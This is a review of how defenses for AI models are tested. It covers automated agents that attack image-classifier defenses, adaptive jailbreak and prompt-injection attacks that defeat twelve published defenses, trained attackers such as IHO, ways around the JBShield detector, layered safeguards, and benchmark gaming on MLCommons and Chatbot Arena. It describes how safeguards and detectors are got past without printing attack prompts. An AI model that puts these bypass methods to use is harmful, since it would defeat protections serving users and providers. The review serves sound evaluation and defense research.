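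Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they selected, and another study found inflated claims for all nine it examined. The thirteen were not a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues chose one defense to illustrate each idea. A random sample would include many variants of adversarial training, which usually hold up better. If the thirteen had been chosen at random, the result would imply with 95% confidence that at least 79% of published defenses can be broken, since $0.79^{13}$ is about 5%. Tramèr and colleagues reported every defense they had selected, but other researchers may leave out failed attacks, because an unsuccessful attack on someone else's defense is hard to publish.

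The most useful number for anyone who uses a shared test would be the share of passing defenses that fail a tailored attack. Case reports cannot provide this number, however many there are. To estimate it, skilled people would have to attack a random sample of the passing defenses, with similar effort on each, which would be very expensive.

AI agents could reduce the work of testing defenses if they could write the attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether they can. They narrowed more than 600,000 preprints to 211 sufficiently different defenses with public code, but could get the code of only 46 papers to run, which gave them 51 working defenses. They added 24 from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten known defenses to be as easy to analyse as possible.

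An agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions within the usual limits. The defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The table gives results for three of Anthropic's Claude models and for the best combination of agents. The last two rows come from the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025).

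| Attacker | Course defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Messy research code caused much of the gap between the two columns. In the first version of the study, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22 and broke 11. It never found the right fix for a misleading gradient, and most of the human attacks in this section depended on finding one.

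Agents failed on many defenses for reasons unrelated to robustness, so the 37% success rate is not an estimate of how many defenses are weak. Carlini, Rando and colleagues warn that even a successful attack is not conclusive, since they may have run some defenses with poor settings. The attacks were cheap, though, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defense in the first version, and the success rate on real defenses rose from 21% to 37% within a few months.

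More recent agents have also improved on human-designed attacks against language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed, tested and revised white-box attacks without human involvement. Their attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods under the same computing budget. The agents did much worse without access to those methods' code.

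## Controlled experiments on language models: fixed suites and adapting attackers

Researchers who test language models for jailbreaks often take their harmful requests from HarmBench or JailbreakBench, two public benchmarks from 2024. Each lists behaviors, which are short descriptions of harmful things someone might ask a model to do. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) credits HarmBench with clearer threat models and scoring than earlier collections, and describes JailbreakBench as a set of runnable attacks and fixed test settings for tracking attacks and defenses over time. RobustBench does much the same for image classifiers, and five of its eight authors also worked on JailbreakBench.

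Researchers mostly reuse the requests and graders from these benchmarks but choose their own attacks, as if image researchers had agreed on CIFAR-10 and its labels but not on AutoAttack. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 jailbreak attacks of seven types and calls the evaluation of attacks and defenses fragmented. It also criticizes existing frameworks for usually reporting only an attack success rate, which doesn't show whether an attack works consistently or works on other models.

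### Twelve defenses against stronger attackers

Developers often test a new defense on a fixed list of prompts that once worked against other models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defenses with attackers that adjust to each defense. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

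Some of these defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks. Others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to turn it against its user. They work in four ways:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add wording to the prompt.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that look for attacks.
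- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

For each defense, Nasr and colleagues picked the attackers they thought most likely to succeed.

| Attacker | How it improves | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | Follows the model's gradients | Settings of an existing attack, used only on RPO |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model writes prompts and learns from their scores | 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case |
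| Evolutionary search | A language model rewrites the best prompts found so far | 800 queries for each test case |
| People | Contestants revise their own prompts | Over 500 participants, 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes |

They tested most of the prompt-injection defenses on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and Slack to do office tasks. The table compares AgentDojo's own fixed attack with the evolutionary search on two models.

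| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
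| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a developer who used it could not have learned whether any of these defenses helped. On Gemini, it made PIGuard and MELON look perfect. PIGuard stopped some of the stronger attacks but reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues predict, but did not show, that a larger budget would raise the success rates on GPT-5 Mini too.

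The remaining five defenses did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

When the attacker knew about the MELON defense, the search's success rate on Llama 3.3 70B rose from 76% to 95%.

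The three defenses that train on attacks share a weakness with thermometer encoding. Their developers used attacks that were weak or prepared in advance, and the models learned to resist those. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training avoids this by attacking the network as it learns.

### People against programs

Contestants and the search attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. The contestants did better partly because up to several hundred people could try a scenario, while the search ran only once. Three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

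The contest also shows why an attack success rate needs a unit, since a defense can have a low rate per submission even though people have beaten it repeatedly. When MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without MELON. But contestants still found 69 successful injections against MELON across the models tested.

### How far the result extends

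Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar defenses out of the twelve they tested because an injection is guaranteed to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. These defenses decide on the model's actions before it reads any untrusted text, so they only suit tasks that the model can plan in advance, which makes the model less useful. But they show that some defenses against prompt injection can withstand this kind of attacker.

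The attackers also had large budgets because the experiments tested whether each defense could be broken, not how many resources breaking it would take. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still help stop unsophisticated attacks.

They call the evaluation of language-model defenses "strictly worse" than image robustness testing was a decade earlier, because developers reuse fixed lists of old prompts and, when they do run an optimizing attack, seldom adapt it to the defense. Their results support this criticism of current practice, but the historical comparison is weaker because they did not count how many developers used each kind of test. Image researchers had also been slow to adopt adaptive tests, as Tramèr and colleagues reported.

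### Why jailbreak testing has no AutoAttack

The twelve tests would be hard to turn into a standard. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, who call for one in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, object that Nasr and colleagues' method needs manual changes for each defense, a lot of computation and access to proprietary models. AutoAttack needs none of these, but it solves an easier problem.

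Jailbreaks have no agreed limit like 8/255. A jailbreak can be a text of any length in any language, or a conversation over several turns, and researchers have not settled which of these a standard attack has to cover.

Text is also harder to search than images. An attacker can move a pixel value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but has to replace a word with another. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used gradient attack on language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a 20-token suffix, whereas AutoAttack uses 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries on an image. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend the other methods.

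Many of the most capable models are closed, so outsiders cannot compute their gradients. Developers also add detectors, which can block a prompt or an answer without revealing why. Researchers can also lose access for sending attacks. OpenAI suspended the account of Limbach and colleagues during preliminary experiments, although they had a research grant for red-teaming access. For similar reasons, they then decided not to test Anthropic's models.

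Automated judges add another source of error because they sometimes count harmless answers as successful attacks. An attacker that learns from such a judge may learn to exploit these errors instead of getting harmful answers from the model.

People are also still better than programs at finding attacks on language models. For image classifiers, simple algorithms such as projected gradient descent found adversarial images far more effectively than any person could. Nasr and colleagues argue that language-model defenses have more in common with computer security, where experts write attacks for one particular system. If they are right, any automatic suite will miss attacks that a skilled person would find.

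### Indirect Harmfulness Optimization

Limbach and colleagues propose Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) as a step towards a standard attack. IHO is a trained attacker that improves using feedback from a judge. They designed it to meet six requirements:

1. Access: it works when the attacker sees only the target's answers.
2. Transferability: it works on behaviors and models it was not trained on.
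3. Adaptability: it adjusts itself to the target's responses.
4. Applicability: it needs little manual work and few queries to the target.
5. Efficiency: it needs little computation for each harmful answer.
6. Harmfulness: it produces seriously harmful answers and keeps improving with more computation.

AutoAttack would fail the first requirement because three of its four attacks use gradients. The third requirement describes an adapting attack, which Limbach and colleagues chose because making attacks by hand for each defense takes too much work.

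The experiments used 60 of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviors for training and the other 40 for testing, with each category equally represented in both groups. Every attack could collect up to 512 answers from the target for each behavior, and one earlier attack was also run with its smaller default budget. An attack counted as successful if the judge gave at least one answer a high enough harmfulness score.

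The earlier attacks included GCG, random variation of prompts and several methods in which one language model attacks another. The table gives results on the 40 test behaviors for two families of open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The second column has the best result that any earlier attack achieved on each target.

| Target | Best earlier attack | IHO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% | 97% |
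| Qwen2.5 7B with a detector | 55% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 25% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers and a detector | 20% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 38% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B with continuous adversarial training | 45% | 53% |

IHO did best on all eight targets, but with only 40 behaviors, some of the differences are small. It led by about three behaviors on each of the two adversarially trained models and by about 19 on Circuit Breakers. On the 60 training behaviors, IHO did best on six targets, tied on one and did slightly worse than an earlier attack on the other.

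Limbach and colleagues also used attackers trained on one model against others. This worked well between models of similar robustness and less well when their robustness differed a lot, in either direction. They then attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an undisclosed detector, allowing 128 attempts per behavior. The two earlier attacks they tried succeeded on 22.5% and 27.5% of behaviors. IHO succeeded on 85.0% when trained on GLM itself and 92.5% when trained on Qwen2.5 32B. An automated judge produced these figures. Human grading lowered the estimates but left IHO ahead.

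### Does it earn the comparison with AutoAttack?

IHO shares some of the features that made AutoAttack useful. The same procedure runs on every target, including systems with detectors, and its attackers work on behaviors that were not in their training. Limbach and colleagues say that their code and models are public.

There is much less evidence for IHO, though. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on dozens of published defenses, while the IHO experiments cover three training-based defenses, one known detector and one commercial system. The experiments mostly compare IHO's results with those of other attacks, not with the developers' claims about their defenses. They also compare IHO with one earlier attack at a time rather than a combination, which could have been stronger.

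IHO also seems to miss many failures. It succeeded on 72% of the test behaviors against Circuit Breakers, while Nasr and colleagues reported 100% against the same defense. The two studies used different behaviors, graders and budgets, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a developer who relied on IHO alone could conclude that Circuit Breakers stops more than a quarter of attacks, even though a more determined attacker might get past it every time.

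Another difficulty is that IHO has to be trained. Limbach and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker trained on one model may need retraining for a target with very different robustness. If two laboratories train IHO separately, they will have different attackers, and their scores may not match. A shared suite could publish one set of trained attackers, but developers could then tune their models against those attackers.

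IHO could already serve as a minimal test for jailbreak defenses, the role that Croce and Hein proposed for AutoAttack. It would need independent tests on many more defenses to become as well established as AutoAttack.

### A detector that passed its developers' adaptive test

JBShield is a defense that checks a model's internal activity for two signals, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are strong enough. Its developers tested it with an attack modified to weaken one signal and strengthen the other, and reported that the attack had a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), the developers did not describe this attack in detail or publish their code for it.

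Derya and Sunar used 100 HarmBench requests for their main tests and built their own attack in three stages. An attack that only suppressed the model's tendency to refuse succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, because JBShield caught nearly all of its prompts. Attacking JBShield's detection signals raised the success rate to as much as 50%. Their final attack did both and reached 53.4%, or 30.7% when JBShield could also alter the model's internal activity to make it refuse. Recalibrating JBShield on different amounts of data did not stop the attack.

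These percentages exclude requests for which the attack produced no candidate prompt. The final attack produced candidates for 88 of the 100 requests and the best version of the second attack for 94, so both percentages correspond to 47 successes. Counted over all 100 requests, the third stage did not improve on the best result. Still, 47 successes in 100 are far from the reported 0%, so the break is clear.

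Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement that checks several layers of the model. It caught all 164 prompts from their attack on JBShield, at a threshold chosen to flag about 5% of legitimate prompts. They designed new attacks on the replacement with full knowledge of how it works. The best one succeeded 7% of the time, using 13 times as many steps.

That result deserves the same caution as JBShield's 0%, because the people who built the defense also designed the attack on it. The replacement missed 42% of prompts from PAIR, an existing attack in which one language model rewrites prompts for another, while JBShield missed 23%. Not every missed prompt would necessarily have produced a harmful answer. A developer should run existing attacks as well as tailored ones, since either can find weaknesses that the other misses. All these experiments used one model, so the figures may differ on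 others.

### Several safeguards at once

Developers often combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two safeguards let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same prompts, and their failures have correlation $\rho$. The share that gets past both is

$$p_{12}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two defenses each let through 10% of prompts and their failures are independent, 1% of prompts get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, 6.4% do.

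Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on two older open models, using JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviors. The table gives attack success rates on their main model, Vicuna 7B, for the three safeguards with the most informative results. The fixed suffix is the same text added to every request, while the tailored attack searches for a new prompt for each behavior and safeguard.

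| Safeguard | Plain request | Fixed suffix | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 32% | 74% |
| Filter for unlikely text | 7% | 0% | 72% |
| Voting over altered copies of the prompt | 3% | 5% | 65% |
| Separate guard model | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The text filter appears to be a perfect defense when tested with the fixed suffix, but it does almost nothing against the tailored attack, which writes fluent sentences. The four safeguards not in the table also make little difference to that attack.

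Even the guard model's 3% depended on the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested a language model that rewrites its own prompts, which got past the guard model 19% of the time with one-thirtieth of the search budget. An evaluation that used only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the guard model.

To find out whether the safeguards fail together, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each one separately and compared which behaviors got through. The correlations for pairs without the guard model were between 0.49 and 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.62, so the link between safeguards mostly reflects that some behaviors are easier to elicit than others, rather than a shared weakness. The result does not show that the safeguards fail independently, and these correlations cannot be used in the formula because each safeguard faced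 different prompts.

The only way to find out how well a combination of safeguards works is to attack it as a whole. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks succeeded against the combined safeguards than separate tests had predicted. The combination also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

### Old attacks on new targets

A list of successful jailbreaks is easy to reuse, but it may be a poor test of any model other than the one it came from. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested this in Security Arena, a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to make another leak a secret, accept false instructions or otherwise break its rules. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier answers, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the previous ones.

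Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both attackers and defenders in 945 contests. In the first round, attackers succeeded against Claude and GPT in 0% of contests and against Gemini in 1.0%. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9% for Claude, 9.5% for GPT and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still rising, so a one-round test would have missed nearly all the failures.

The attackers benefited from feedback as well as from extra tries. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the resulting answers won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without this history also had 15 attempts but won none.

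Jain and colleagues then replayed the prompts from 62 successful contests unchanged. The prompts worked again on the same model in 67.2% of trials but on the other two models in only 11.8%. Prompts that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while prompts that had succeeded against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A developer who tests a stronger model with jailbreaks collected from a weaker one may therefore get a reassuring result that is poor evidence of how the stronger model would do against an attacker that adapts to it.

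The benchmark's settings also affect the result. In one experiment, letting the defender remember earlier rounds lowered the attackers' success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. Which rate is more relevant depends on whether a real attacker can open a new session after each refusal or has to continue the same conversation. Most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario had only five contests, so small differences between the models are not reliable. The attackers were language models that sometimes refuse to attack, and skilled people might have found more failures.

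### Keeping a suite up to date

A fixed suite of jailbreaks becomes outdated as researchers publish new attacks, and adding those by hand takes time. In Jailbreak Foundry, Fang and colleagues use AI agents to add them. One agent reads a paper and writes a plan, another writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan. Each finished attack runs in the same harness as the others.

They reproduced 30 attacks, eight of them from the paper alone because they had no official code. An attack took 28 minutes on average. To check the results, they ran each attack under the conditions described in its paper and compared its success rate with the published one. The average difference was only 0.26 percentage points, partly because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The average absolute difference was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published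 rate to 20 points above it.

This check guards against faulty attack code like DEEPSEC's. The agents try to repair an attack if it does more than 10 points worse than reported in its paper, but they don't recheck one that does much better. The average of 0.26 points is therefore somewhat flattering.

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with the same requests and the same judge. A developer could use such a collection to quickly check whether a newly published attack works on an existing model. The scores would be harder to compare over time. A model tested in June could look safer than one tested in December just because it faced fewer attacks, so anyone reporting a score would need to include the version of the suite.

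Faster updates also don't fix the main weakness of a fixed suite. The agents reproduce published attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues, like Derya and Sunar, got their results by adjusting attacks to a particular defense. Public attacks are also easy to train against, which is one reason for benchmarks such as MLCommons's to keep some of their attacks hidden.

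## Benchmarks with secret test sets: MLCommons and Chatbot Arena

Some benchmarks keep their prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops industry benchmarks for AI, does this with its safety and jailbreak tests. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes, has no fixed list to leak because visitors write new prompts every day. Both arrangements make the test harder to memorise, but developers can still train against well-known types of attack, or test many versions of a model and publish only the best score.

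### AILuminate

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the safety benchmark that MLCommons later built its jailbreak benchmark on. AILuminate tests how chatbots answer prompts meant to elicit dangerous, illegal or otherwise unwanted content in 12 hazard categories, and grades them on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. It has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, divided into a public practice set and a private official set. Developers can use the practice prompts to find weaknesses, but the grade is based on the official ones. A model that has only memorised the practice prompts should therefore do worse on the official set.

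The two sets cover the same hazards in the same style, so a good official grade mainly predicts how a model will answer similar prompts and is weak evidence of how it will handle disguised requests. *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, October 2025) therefore compared how systems answered AILuminate prompts with and without a jailbreak. According to MLCommons, none of the 39 models tested had a jailbreak score equal to its safety score.

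### From seed prompts to a score

That version was a draft with anonymous results. In the first full version, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, name the eight systems they tested. All are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The test works like this:

1. **Choosing systems.** Maple and colleagues ranked models by recent downloads and took at most one per company in each of two size classes. Two of the ten they selected became unavailable, which left three models with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger ones.
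2. **Choosing requests.** They tried about 12,000 AILuminate practice prompts on 12 models and looked for prompts that at least two models had answered unsafely but most others had answered safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 "seed prompts" for each of eleven hazard categories, 264 in all.
3. **Adding attacks.** They rewrote the seed prompts using twelve known jailbreaks, such as role-play, encodings and instructions to answer in a fixed format.
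4. **Collecting answers.** Each system received the plain and rewritten prompts, always in a new conversation.
5. **Judging.** An ensemble of language models marked each answer as safe or unsafe.

The judges first check whether the answer is a refusal and decode it if necessary. They then score it from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimization measures whether the answer treats the harmful behavior as acceptable, and Enablement measures how much practical help it gives. In nine of the eleven categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so an answer that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it is still unsafe.

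Maple and colleagues calibrated the ensemble on 859 answers rated by people. Nine raters largely agreed about the first 40, but one person rated the other 819. The researchers also dropped one of the twelve attacks from the results because of a problem with the judges.

### The Resilience Gap

The main result is the Resilience Gap, which is the fall in the share of safe answers when the jailbreaks are added:

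$$\mathrm{RG} = \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of answers judged safe. It fell from 88.92% for plain requests to 81.35% under attack, a drop of 7.57 percentage points. The table gives the figures for five of the eleven categories.

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
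| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 points |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |
| All eleven | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 points |

The gap was largest in the two categories where systems most reliably refused plain requests. The figures for plain requests come from small samples, though. Each category has 192 answers, from 24 requests to each of eight systems, so 1.56% is only three answers.

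The gap also differed greatly by model size. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models and, if the overall average weights every system equally, must have averaged roughly zero for the five larger ones. Maple and colleagues call the difference preliminary because they tested so few models. One of the small models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had also helped generate one attack's prompts and select the attack settings, so its gap may be too large.

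The average gap in the draft version was 19.8 points. MLCommons then changed the systems, requests, attacks and judges, so the fall to 7.57 is not evidence that models have become safer.

Errors by the judges add uncertainty. On the human-rated answers, the ensemble missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The 37.9% rate cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole, because the judges would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, and they flagged only 18.65% even under attack. Their error rate on the benchmark's own answers is therefore unknown, and it may differ between plain and attacked prompts. If the judges wrongly flagged 3% of safe answers to plain requests and 10% of safe answers to jailbreaks, a system that never gave an unsafe answer would still show a 7-point gap between the two.

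### Systems that did better under attack

Three of the large models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, which means that they gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons but cannot tell which is right:

- The model did not understand the rewritten request, for example because it failed to decode it.
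- The judges did not understand an encoded answer and marked it safe.
- The model recognised the jailbreak and refused.

The third possibility could be real protection or a form of overfitting. A developer can train a model to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, regardless of the request inside it. Such a model would resemble Roth and colleagues' image detector, which caught no attacks that lacked the peculiarities it relied on. A model that refuses familiar role-play templates might be just as easy to fool with an unfamiliar one.

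Testers could check this by putting harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks. If the model refuses those too, it is probably reacting to the jailbreak's form. Maple and colleagues say they may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future. They also recommend reading resilience scores alongside capability scores, because a system that refuses everything would look perfectly safe.

The attacks may have been weak against these models. MLCommons chose the settings that worked best on three other models, two of them small, and sent the resulting prompts to every system without adjusting them. Jain and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks often fail when replayed on a different model, so a low success rate may be due more to the prompts than to the system's robustness.

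MLCommons averages results across the attacks, which can also produce a negative gap. Suppose a system answers 11.08% of plain requests unsafely, and one of the eleven attacks works on every request while the other ten never work. The average unsafe rate under attack is then 1/11, or 9.1%, and the Resilience Gap is about −2 points, although anyone who knows the right attack can succeed every time.

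Carlini found the same fault in DEEPSEC's averages. Under AutoAttack's scoring rule, a request would count as safe only if the system withstood the plain version and all eleven attacks, so the gap could never be negative. The benchmark's attacks differed considerably in strength, with role-play and templates producing unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average and several other categories only 12% to 15%. Goel and colleagues acknowledged in the draft version that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and said the score was not meant to measure risk.

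### One prompt, known attacks, open models

The benchmark covers single text prompts and published types of attack. It does not test longer conversations, images, models that use tools, or attackers who revise their prompts after a refusal. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single prompts with longer conversations on 15 models. In longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro. The rate fell for some models, including by almost 35 points for Nova Lite, so a single-prompt score cannot simply be adjusted upwards to estimate the rate in longer conversations.

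Keeping the prompts secret limits which systems can be tested. Testing a closed model means sending the prompts to its developer's servers, where the developer could keep them. MLCommons left closed models out of this version partly for that reason and partly because their terms of service may forbid adversarial testing. The jailbreak benchmark therefore omits many of the most widely used models.

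FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested leading closed models and estimated the cost of attacking them. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. A cost estimate is easier to relate to a real attacker than an average over a fixed test set, though it depends on the testers' skill.

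### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not whether they are safe. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site's operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and sets the probability that it beats model $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

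A 100-point lead on the Arena's scale corresponds to winning about 64% of contests. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that people now evaluate billions of dollars of investment based on Arena scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from about two million contests and argued that the ranking was distorted. It mainly objected that LMArena let companies test several unnamed versions of a model and publish only the one they preferred. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release Llama 4. These counts are approximate because the researchers identified each model's developer by asking the model.

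Choosing the best of several scores tends to overstate performance even if all the versions are equally good, because each score contains random error and the highest score is usually one that the error raised. If a company tests 27 identical copies of a model and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

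They also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but their paper is inconsistent about the result. The main text reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, while a summary reports about 100 points from ten.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates the real bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that this shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It also notes that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap.

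The copies' scores are compatible with chance, as LMArena says, but a company can exploit chance by publishing the better of two scores. New votes correct the resulting error, but the company keeps the advantage of having found the version that Arena voters like best. LMArena regards that as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That depends on whether Arena voters want the same things as other users. If voters prefer a particular style, a company with 27 versions can choose the one closest to that style without making its models more useful elsewhere.

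New prompts do not fully prevent overfitting either. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts their company, Cohere, received through the Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. They then trained three copies of a small model on different amounts of Arena data and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
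|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show what human voters would prefer. MMLU is also a limited comparison, since a model could become much better at open-ended conversation without gaining knowledge. Still, the experiment shows that Arena data helps a model do well on Arena-like prompts. Companies with more models on the site receive more of that data, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI together received almost 40% of it.

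The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says any company could test private versions, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that companies may test several versions, which suggests the existing policy was unclear. Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as their paper acknowledges. LMArena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it did for OpenAI or xAI.

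Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example three. LMArena offered a narrower change. If a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena will mark the published score "provisional" until the released model has received 2,000 new votes. This deals with lucky scores but not with companies selecting the versions that best suit voters' tastes. Publishing the number of versions tested would at least let readers judge how much selection occurred.

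MLCommons largely avoided this problem in its jailbreak benchmark by choosing the systems itself. It gave developers 14 days' notice and would have withheld a result only if a licence prohibited publication, which none did. It now plans to offer benchmarking as a service. If customers can order repeated private runs and decide which to publish, they could select the best score without seeing any prompts. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to address a similar problem by limiting what competitors learn from repeated scores.

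### Secrecy against reproducibility

MLCommons publishes its scoring rules, its classification of attacks and the judges' measured error rates. It withholds the attack prompts and code, the names of the attacks, and the models and instructions that make up the judge ensemble. Maple and colleagues say the secrecy is meant to stop developers from tuning their systems to the test and to avoid giving attackers ready-made tools.

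The protection against tuning is only partial. The seed prompts come from AILuminate's public practice set, although MLCommons intends to use the private official set in future. All the attacks are versions of known techniques, many from published papers. Developers cannot train on the exact test prompts, but they can easily generate similar ones. Attackers can also find the techniques elsewhere, though a tested collection would save them work.

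Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the attacks. Carlini found the faults in DEEPSEC by examining its code, and researchers exposed the weakness of the MeanSparse networks on RobustBench by attacking them with a better method. Nobody except MLCommons's authorised reviewers can check its hidden attacks in these ways. Maple and colleagues report that they sometimes could not reproduce an attack's published success rate, perhaps because newer models resist it or because the original study defined success differently. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish either from a faulty implementation. JailbreakBench instead requires researchers to publish their jailbreak prompts, which makes results easier to check but also makes it easier to train models against those prompts.

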